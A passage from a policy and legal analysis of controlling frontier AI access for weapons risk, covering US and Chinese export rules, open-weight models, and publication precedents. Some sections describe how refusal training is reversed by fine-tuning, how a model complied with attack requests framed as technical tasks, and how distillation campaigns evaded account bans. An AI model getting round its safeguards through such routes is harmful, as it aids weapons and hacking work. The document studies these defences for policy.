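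The third weakness is the old problem of remote use. The department could argue that access to a model amounts to receiving the technology, because it makes distillation possible. *Harvard Law Review* counters this by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a model one.

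Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide the point. Companies still don't know whether BIS thinks it can control answers.

Sanctions law would not have been much safer. The Treasury already bans the supply of some cloud services to Russia, so its sanctions powers clearly cover services. But Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", and Legion argues that a model's answers fall into that category.

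### The November rule on rented chips

BIS took a different approach in the rule that came into force on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been able to rent them by connecting to data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The new rule regulates the chips rather than the connection. Anyone who ships an advanced chip, or transfers one already abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. This avoids the doubt about whether remote use counts as an export, because shipping a chip to Malaysia is clearly an export.

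According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting customers among linked data centres or by changing a chip's use after it arrives. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer or user belongs to an American company. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

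"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips*

At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable assumption for training, 760 of these chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for general-purpose models in Biden's reporting rule. The 760-chip threshold is therefore well suited to stopping a Chinese company from training a frontier model on rented American chips.

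The limit is poorly suited to stopping a weapons institute. Biden's threshold for biological AI models was 10²³ operations, which the same 760 chips could perform in under four days. Running a finished model takes even less computing power. A few servers with eight chips each can run many large open-weight models, so an institute that wanted a private model for its virologists could rent them without coming near the limit.

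That isn't really a fault in the rule, since BIS designed it to slow the training of rival models. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) sees the rule as a sign of growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design. BIS (2026) mentions neither in its announcement, and says only that the rule should prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions.

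A licensing officer can ask who bought a chip and where it is, because a chip is a physical object with a serial number. But the chip works equally well for a cancer laboratory and a weapons laboratory. A company that controls its model's answers can treat the two differently when it can tell them apart. Chip controls may still help indirectly against a weapons programme. They can make rival models lag further behind American ones, which lengthens the delay a programme can face when it is denied help from American models.

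American policy on chips has been inconsistent, however. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell some advanced chips directly to China, on conditions. Buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker sells for use in the United States. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, think the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 helps Chinese firms make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. Direct sales also make it harder to justify stopping Chinese firms from renting similar chips in Malaysia.

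### China's Announcement No. 48

China is now building its own AI export controls. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). The public had until November 15 to comment.

Only the scheme's duty to register is in force so far, though news reports such as *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) can give the impression that the whole scheme is. Until the revised list takes effect, a Chinese company must tell the ministry before it sells one of these technologies to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership. The company must name the recipient, the country and the intended use.

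The ministry has been much clearer than Washington about remote use. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, the ministry's spokesperson said that installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would be an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface would not. A company that ran the model on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence. Lutnick's June order did nearly the reverse by stopping foreigners from using models that had never left Anthropic's control.

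Neither country controls technology that is already published, but they treat the act of publishing differently. In the United States, publishing a model takes it outside the regulations. China would treat open-sourcing a listed technology as an export that qualifies for an automatic licence or similarly easy treatment. This should change little for Chinese developers at first, but it would give Beijing a record of what they release and possibly a way to refuse permission later. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported in July that officials were considering limits on open-weight models too.

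Hacking is the main stated worry in China as well. The commerce ministry wants to ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code, and it warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could misuse such tools, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻. The biomedical proposals cover some work on disease-causing microbes, but in the Xinhua account the spokesperson discussed licensing deals and public health, not weapons.

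China's rules matter to American policy because Chinese models are the most likely substitute for American ones. If Beijing kept its best models at home, an Iranian or North Korean institute would have fewer alternatives, and denying it American models would achieve more. But the October draft doesn't restrict remote use or existing open models, which would be the two easiest ways for a foreign institute to get a Chinese model.

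### What each tool could stop, and at what price

| Tool | What it could stop | Cost to American firms and allies | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for closed weights | Copies going to foreign partners or insecure data centres | Slower service abroad, and trouble employing foreign engineers | Fairly easy for large companies, useless against thieves |
| Ban on all foreign use of a model | Open use from abroad | Loss of the model for every ally, and for Americans too if the company can't check nationality | Needs identity checks on every user |
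| Letter about a named institute or reseller | Continued supply once the company has been warned | Small | Depends on intelligence, and on recognising new front companies |
| November chip rule | Training of large models on rented American chips | Lost cloud business, and licences for buyers in five more countries | Checks on data centres and their customers' owners |

The June ban was the worst of these tools for keeping models from a weapons programme. It applied equally to a hospital in Toronto and a military laboratory in Russia. An American citizen working for a foreign government could have kept access under its terms, while an immigrant engineer trying to fix the safeguards could not. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that part of the problem is that the law is designed for one party handing an identifiable thing to another, whereas anyone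 can use a cloud model at any time.

Allies also learned that Washington could, without warning, switch off a tool they relied on. CEPA, a think tank on relations between the United States and Europe, thinks the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, but a European hospital choosing a supplier may care more about whether it could lose the service again.

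This harm can continue after the order ends. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls deprive American companies of the revenue they need for their next products, and push buyers towards alternatives that may be inferior but are better than nothing. American companies would also see less of what those users do. If a scientist moved from Claude to a Chinese model, Anthropic's investigators could no longer see the work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI at all. That may be true in the long run, but delaying the spread could still be worthwhile.

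For CBRN weapons, the most promising tool is the letter about a named institute or reseller. Officials could issue it under the existing weapons rules, without stretching the meaning of "export", and it would not affect other foreign customers. Since the companies' own regional blocks already exclude most of these institutes, officials would mainly use letters to tell a company about a customer it had failed to recognise. Anthropic has promised to report misuse quickly, and its reports could help officials identify which resellers to investigate. Speed is the obvious weakness, because the operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days, and a letter naming the old company would not automatically cover a new one.

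Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the June episode happened because there was no trusted process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could at least use an existing temporary category for new technologies to publish technical criteria, so that developers would know what worries the government. Criteria for hacking would be easier to write than criteria for dual-use biology. If Congress extends the law to remote use, it could avoid repeating the June episode by limiting the new power to particular users and purposes, as the existing weapons rules do, and by requiring BIS to give its reasons.

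## What happens to these controls when a model's weights are published or its abilities copied?

Account bans, classifiers and export licences all depend on a company controlling the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and neither the developer nor the Commerce Department can switch it off. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Anthropic says that several of the companies behind them trained their models partly on Claude's answers, so an American model may help a foreign weapons programme even if nobody in the programme ever opens an account with its developer.

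### No account to close

A developer can't cut off a virologist who has downloaded an open-weight model by closing an account. The developer may supply a classifier with the weights, but the user doesn't have to run it. A regional block fails as soon as one person in an approved country passes the file to someone in a blocked one. Nobody outside the laboratory sees the requests made to a private copy, so investigators can't use them to start an inquiry.

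One kind of safeguard is built into the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, and a downloaded model will still refuse many of them. But this training changes which questions a model answers much more than what it knows, so a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning) can reverse it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to make such safeguards permanent all failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

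### Training a model without the dangerous knowledge

A more promising approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dual-use biology from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. They still did poorly after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier methods could withstand.

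The computing needed to reverse this safeguard costs little, however. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts it at under $100, assuming that someone already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text is the real obstacle. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous one would need rarer expertise. Their argument holds for amateurs, but a state institute already employs people who could assemble the text, and $200,000 is a small part of its budget. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when a test supplied it, so filtering limits the information a model stores more than its ability to use information it is given.

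Maiwald and colleagues tested the same idea on biological AI models. They trained versions of ESM-2, a protein model, without viral proteins. The larger versions were worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but about the same on other proteins. The loss grew with model size, which is encouraging, but most of it was in one family of viruses. Retraining on the missing data restored the ability for about $80, even in the largest model (3 billion parameters).

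Actively suppressing the knowledge during training may work better than only leaving it out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in and found that a suppressed model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up as a filtered one. If the same factor applied to the protein models, the cost would rise from $80 to $1,600. Whether filtering gives any lasting protection is also disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the researchers represented the model mathematically, and that an unfiltered model can easily be given the same apparent resistance.

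So these methods may be worth using against amateurs, who often lack the data and the skill, but they are close to useless against a state. They also make a model less useful to vaccine researchers, because it knows less about viruses. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that might reduce this problem. The developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and removes that part before release. It can then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one only to vetted users.

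### Why publish at all?

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, and other researchers have since challenged the results. In 2026, CAISI tested a Chinese model by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to test Claude without its safeguards.

Open models also protect privacy, because a hospital or drug company can run one on its own machines and send nothing to anyone. They hold prices down too. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competitors that customers can host and adapt themselves. A biologist whom no American company will vet can still use an open model, which matters most to scientists in poor or blocked countries.

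The most influential argument in Washington is about China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority, because otherwise the world will build on Chinese ones. An essay in Lawfare accepts that the weapons risks are real but argues that it matters more whose models everyone else builds on.

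Safer American models could win most of the market without hindering a weapons programme, unless the competition drove Chinese developers out of business or led them to copy the safeguards. Hospitals and banks might well choose a safer model if it were as good and as cheap, but a weapons scientist would use whichever model answered questions about weapons.

### What Washington has decided

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised against restricting the open models then available. It wanted the government to remain able to restrict them in case "countries of concern" exploited them, according to CEPA's *Curbing Code*. The article also cites the American controls on encryption software in the 1990s, which the Clinton administration loosened in 1996 after they had hurt American companies with little sign of achieving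 their aims. Encryption is a fair comparison for enforcement, since software that anyone can copy is hard to confine, but a weaker one for harm, because encryption mainly protects its users.

The Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan went further and encouraged open models. A year later, officials were worried about Chinese open models. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. The reported aim was to protect investment in American frontier models. A listing would make it harder for a Chinese developer to buy American chips, but it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

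Some American developers test their models for biological risks before publishing the weights, though no federal rule requires it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. It concluded that even this version fell short of its High level. This is the right kind of test for an open model because users can modify the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for tests under malicious fine-tuning, but says nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

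OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could already do. That is a sensible defence of a single release. But if every developer compares its model with the previous one, developers can together release a large amount of dangerous ability in small steps, without anyone deciding to.

American developers of biological AI models have mostly relied on filtering training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues note that another team has already improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes.

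### How far behind are the Chinese models?

CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models. In spring 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in general ability (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the gap in hacking ability. In July it estimated that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

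The newest result concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI whose weights were published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on simulated company networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one network the Chinese model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference means nothing with so few attempts, but the two models clearly perform at a similar level. The Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 in June, but by November anyone could download a model about as good at these tasks.

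| Chinese model | Tested by | Ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Hacking | 5 months |

None of these figures measures help with chemical or biological weapons. The closest evidence from CAISI is on general science. GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4% of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On harder olympiad problems in the same subjects, it scored 74.5%, about five points behind both. These tests are public, so a developer may have trained its model on the same or similar questions. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while the two American models scored 60.7% and 78%. The true gap in science may therefore be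 wider than the public scores suggest.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested biology directly and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but it still answered far more than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so some of those answers may have been wrong. It did not report a similar test for chemistry. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused to build a working attack when CAISI presented the request as a technical task. The technical-task result is more relevant here because state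 scientists rarely announce a malicious purpose.

Even good refusals would offer little protection in an open model, because users can remove them. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model might do more. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that it cut hacking data before publishing the model. In AISI's tests, however, the model refused none of the hacking tasks and did as well as Mythos 5. Either the cut was small or the model acquired the skill in other ways, perhaps from ordinary programming.

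### What is left of the case for denial

If a model doubles the speed of a weapons programme and the best Chinese model lags the best American one by four to eight months, denying the programme the American model delays it by two to four months. The delay could be longer if Chinese models are further behind in biology than in hacking, but outsiders don't have a good measurement of that.

A secret programme might prefer the Chinese model anyway. Its security officers would not want an American company to store its scientists' questions, and it can run an open model on its own computers. The state-linked biologists in Anthropic's cases sent their research plans to an American server through a reseller, so they are probably not the most secretive scientists their governments employ. The most worrying work may be happening on private copies of open models, where no company can detect it.

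Denying adversaries the strongest models still makes sense, since a few months' delay may matter in a crisis. The lag between closed and open models also gives governments warning and some time to prepare. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. But there is little reason to deny access to an older American model once an equally good Chinese one is free to download. Blocking Opus 4.6 in late 2026, for example, would mainly inconvenience people who don't want to run their own servers.

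Beijing could strengthen the case for denial by keeping its best models closed. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Some observers took his support for open source as a promise that open Chinese releases would continue. Webster thinks China hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control.

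### 190 million exchanges

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. It is a normal way to make a small, cheap model, and companies often use it on their own models. Anthropic objects to rivals that do it covertly, through false accounts, to copy abilities they haven't paid to develop.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese companies, with what it calls high confidence.

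| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
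| SenseTime, MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

These total about 190 million exchanges, but that isn't the number of examples the companies trained on. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up material it had already collected, and Moonshot's total probably includes ordinary customers' questions. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models to collect customers' questions and the models' answers.

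Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another, so even a very large operation can survive a ban for a while.

Two of the companies also passed their customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers. Someone whom Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage, and Moonshot sent the request to Claude. DeepSeek did the same with requests from a person working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry. Neither case involved CBRN weapons, but they show that a foreign military user can reach an American model without knowing it. Such a user has not evaded any controls, so a company that treats evasion as a sign of bad intent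 could easily misread the case.

Restricting access seems to have helped. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is not open to the public. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities, then gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

### Do dangerous abilities come along?

Anthropic argues that distillation is a weapons risk as well as a commercial one. It says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because the model learns general reasoning that it can apply to any subject. The distilled model does not acquire Claude's safeguards.

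A model distilled from another model's answers does not necessarily inherit its safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers stay on its servers, so copying answers would not reproduce them. The new model can learn to refuse if its training examples include refusals, but its developer can leave those out. The developer can also add its own safeguards, as Z.ai evidently did to some extent. The safety of a distilled model therefore depends on what its developer chooses to do, and once the weights are public, users can remove whatever safeguards it has.

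The claim about abilities is plausible but much harder to check, because Anthropic doesn't give scores or model sizes or describe the experiment. The facts of virology are in journals that a Chinese company can train on, so copying Claude would mainly add skill in using those facts. That skill could still matter a great deal to an expert who wants help choosing experiments.

However, a student model does not automatically acquire everything its teacher can do. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used distillation to remove an ability by training the student only on filtered material. But the largest model in that experiment had 500 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Kimi K3, and a student that reasons well might work out more of what was left out.

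Hacking provides a rough test at full scale. Kimi K3, released in July, did well on general programming but was far behind the best American models at the hardest hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A student model may copy common skills well and rare ones badly. The comparison is shaky, since CAISI based Kimi K3's score on a single set of 41 tasks. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the gains to using much more computing for practice on tasks after the initial training. Copied answers may have helped too, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

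A proper test would start with two identical models. Researchers would train one on copied exchanges with all the biology removed and the other on an equal amount of text from other sources, then compare how well the two do on biology. Anthropic could publish the scores without revealing anything dangerous.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer. Cheap open models take customers from it, and a complaint about copying carries more weight in Washington if it is also a warning about weapons. The report includes no replies from the seven companies, and outsiders cannot examine the account records behind the accusations. SenseTime, for instance, might say it bought its data in good faith. But Anthropic gains little by admitting that a rival could take millions of answers a day from it, so the campaigns are probably real. Any estimate of how much they add to anyone's ability to make a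 weapon is still a guess.

### Where export controls can still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A more pessimistic article in Just Security accepts that controls can buy time and protect some sensitive military technologies, but argues that they are unlikely to succeed when open releases and the people who adapt them are spread around the world. For CBRN weapons, the usefulness of each chokepoint depends on what a weapons programme would still need after downloading a model.

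Running a published model requires chips, but not many. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it is compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. Those 16 chips are far below the threshold in the November rule on rented chips. A limit low enough to cover them would also cover many universities and small companies.

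The government could also require American cloud companies and websites that host models to check who runs a large open model, or to take down a particularly dangerous one. That would inconvenience a front company renting servers in Virginia, but it would not affect an institute with its own machines, which could get the same model from a Chinese site.

Expert help is harder to replace. A weapons programme adapting an open model to its own work may need specialists and unpublished data. Existing export rules on support for such programmes and on unpublished technology still apply, whatever has happened to the model's weights. These rules would constrain a poor or isolated country more than Russia or China, which train many of their own specialists.

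The government could also act before publication, while only the developer has the weights. Export law doesn't generally cover published weights, and whether a developer has a free-speech right to publish them is a separate legal question. Congress could still require a test like OpenAI's, with fine-tuning meant to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, for any large American model whose developer plans to release the weights. Congress can't require this of the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, so the test would be most useful for models that are clearly better than the Chinese ones at biology or chemistry.

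A weapons programme still needs equipment and materials, whichever model it uses. Export controls on those goods work the same way whether the scientists consulted Claude, Kimi or a textbook.

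## When may research and its publication be restricted for national security?

American scientists can publish most of their research without the government's permission, even if a foreign weapons institute will read it. The main exceptions are classified work and almost anything about the design of nuclear weapons. Officials have sometimes tried to stop other publications, with mixed success. Whether they could stop a company from publishing a model's weights is an open legal question.

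### The default since 1985

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was using American science to improve its weapons, and they debated whether to control what universities published. President Ronald Reagan decided mostly against it in National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control, the agency funding the research has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

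Reagan had some evidence for this policy. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had concluded that a significant amount of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that little of it came through universities and open publication. Classification is also expensive because it requires cleared staff and secure rooms, which gives officials a reason not to classify ordinary science.

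The directive applies only to federally funded work at universities and laboratories, so it does not protect research that an AI company pays for itself. It also allows any restriction that Congress has enacted. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole for further controls.

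The Trump administration has kept research open in principle while restricting who takes part. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) includes a ban on funding fundamental research at high-risk organisations, such as companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. In July the National Science Foundation announced plans to stop researchers from using its money to collaborate with foreign organisations that the Pentagon and other agencies had flagged as security risks, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). These rules can keep American money away from such organisations, but people there can still read the published papers.

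### A hydrogen bomb in a magazine

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the broadest statutory exception to open publication. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Such data is restricted even if no official has classified it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Under the U.S. Code, the government has to declassify whatever it can release "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

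In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that it could censor even public information if someone had combined it into something dangerous. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction, which was, as far as he knew, the first ban of its kind in American history.

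Warren feared that the article would help "a medium size nation" develop a hydrogen bomb faster by sparing it some approaches that don't work. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because that takes a large industry and a team of capable scientists. He noted that physicists in the 1930s took about a year to notice a French team's mistake about chain reactions, although the missing idea seems elementary in hindsight. Warren was asking what a government with money and scientists would still lack, and few of the published tests of AI models have tried to answer that.

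He also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, someone could correct the mistake later, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In the condition for when denial is worthwhile, this means that a very large *H* outweighs everything else. Such reasoning is hard to limit, since an official could say much the same about many papers on contagious viruses.

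The ban lasted only a few months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to identify published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another newspaper published a second revealing letter, the government dropped its case. An appeals court vacated the injunction and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts. No higher court ever ruled on whether the government can stop a citizen from publishing information that was born secret.

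A language model trained on public documents can do what Morland did, much faster. If the government's argument in 1979 was right, an answer that assembles public facts into a working weapon design might be restricted data from the moment the model produces it. Under the section of the Act that Warren applied, disclosing the answer would be illegal only if the company had reason to believe the data would injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Biology and chemistry have no comparable law.

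### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 two teams with American government funding, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. Each team had changed the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for people. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections.

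A federal advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the papers in October 2011 and judged that publishing them in full would do more harm than good. It wanted the journals to print the conclusions without the methods, and the government to set up a secure way to give the methods to scientists with a legitimate need. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains why this plan failed. Countries share flu samples under an international agreement that entitles them to benefit from the research, and some might have become less willing to share if the United States had withheld results. A panel at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. In April 2012 the American board reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on a revised version of Fouchier's. Both journals then published the papers.

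The government could not have forced the teams to wait. The board's advice was not binding, and each team had submitted its paper to a journal in another country. Nature, which published Kawaoka's paper, said that in future it would not consider redacting key details of any paper or limiting access to it.

The more useful lesson was to review research earlier. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects but did not learn that the results were dual-use until the manuscripts were ready. A policy introduced in March 2012 therefore required agencies to look for such work among the projects they fund. NIH found 785 projects on the pathogens and toxins covered by the policy and designated ten as dual-use research of concern, so early review need not delay much biological research. If an agency finds a problem, it can ask for changes to the experiment or stop funding it. President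 Trump used that power more broadly in May 2025, when he ordered a pause in federally funded gain-of-function research that officials considered dangerous.

Fundamental research is exempt from export controls but, as the Congressional Research Service points out, it loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. The laboratory may then need an export licence before it shares the work with a foreign colleague, even one on its own staff.

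### Encryption and the right to publish code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence to "export" the program, a paper explaining it, or instructions in plain English. They later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 two of three appeals judges ruled in his favour.

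Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) treats source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as expression. She reasoned that cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can operate a machine, but Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of direct functionality" removes its protection as expression. Limiting the rules to exports didn't help the government's case, because the rules counted putting code on the internet, where foreigners could read it, as an export. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in reading it.

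Fletcher struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a rule or order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Officials could refuse a license for anything they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also delay an application indefinitely by referring it to the President, and no court could review their decision.

Bernstein is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. Chief Judge Hug withdrew Fletcher's opinion in September 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before that panel ruled. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)* treats an earlier trial court decision as the leading case on encryption. But a different appeals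 court held in Junger v. Daley in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

### Are model weights speech?

A trained programmer could read Snuffle, which filled fewer than four printed pages, but nobody can read Kimi K3's weights, which are 2.8 trillion numbers, in the same way. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes roughly this case against protecting weights. It argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a chatbot's opinion on the best Beatle may be one that no human at the company holds, so it is hard to regard as a message from one person to another. It concedes, however, that the First Amendment could invalidate some laws on AI.

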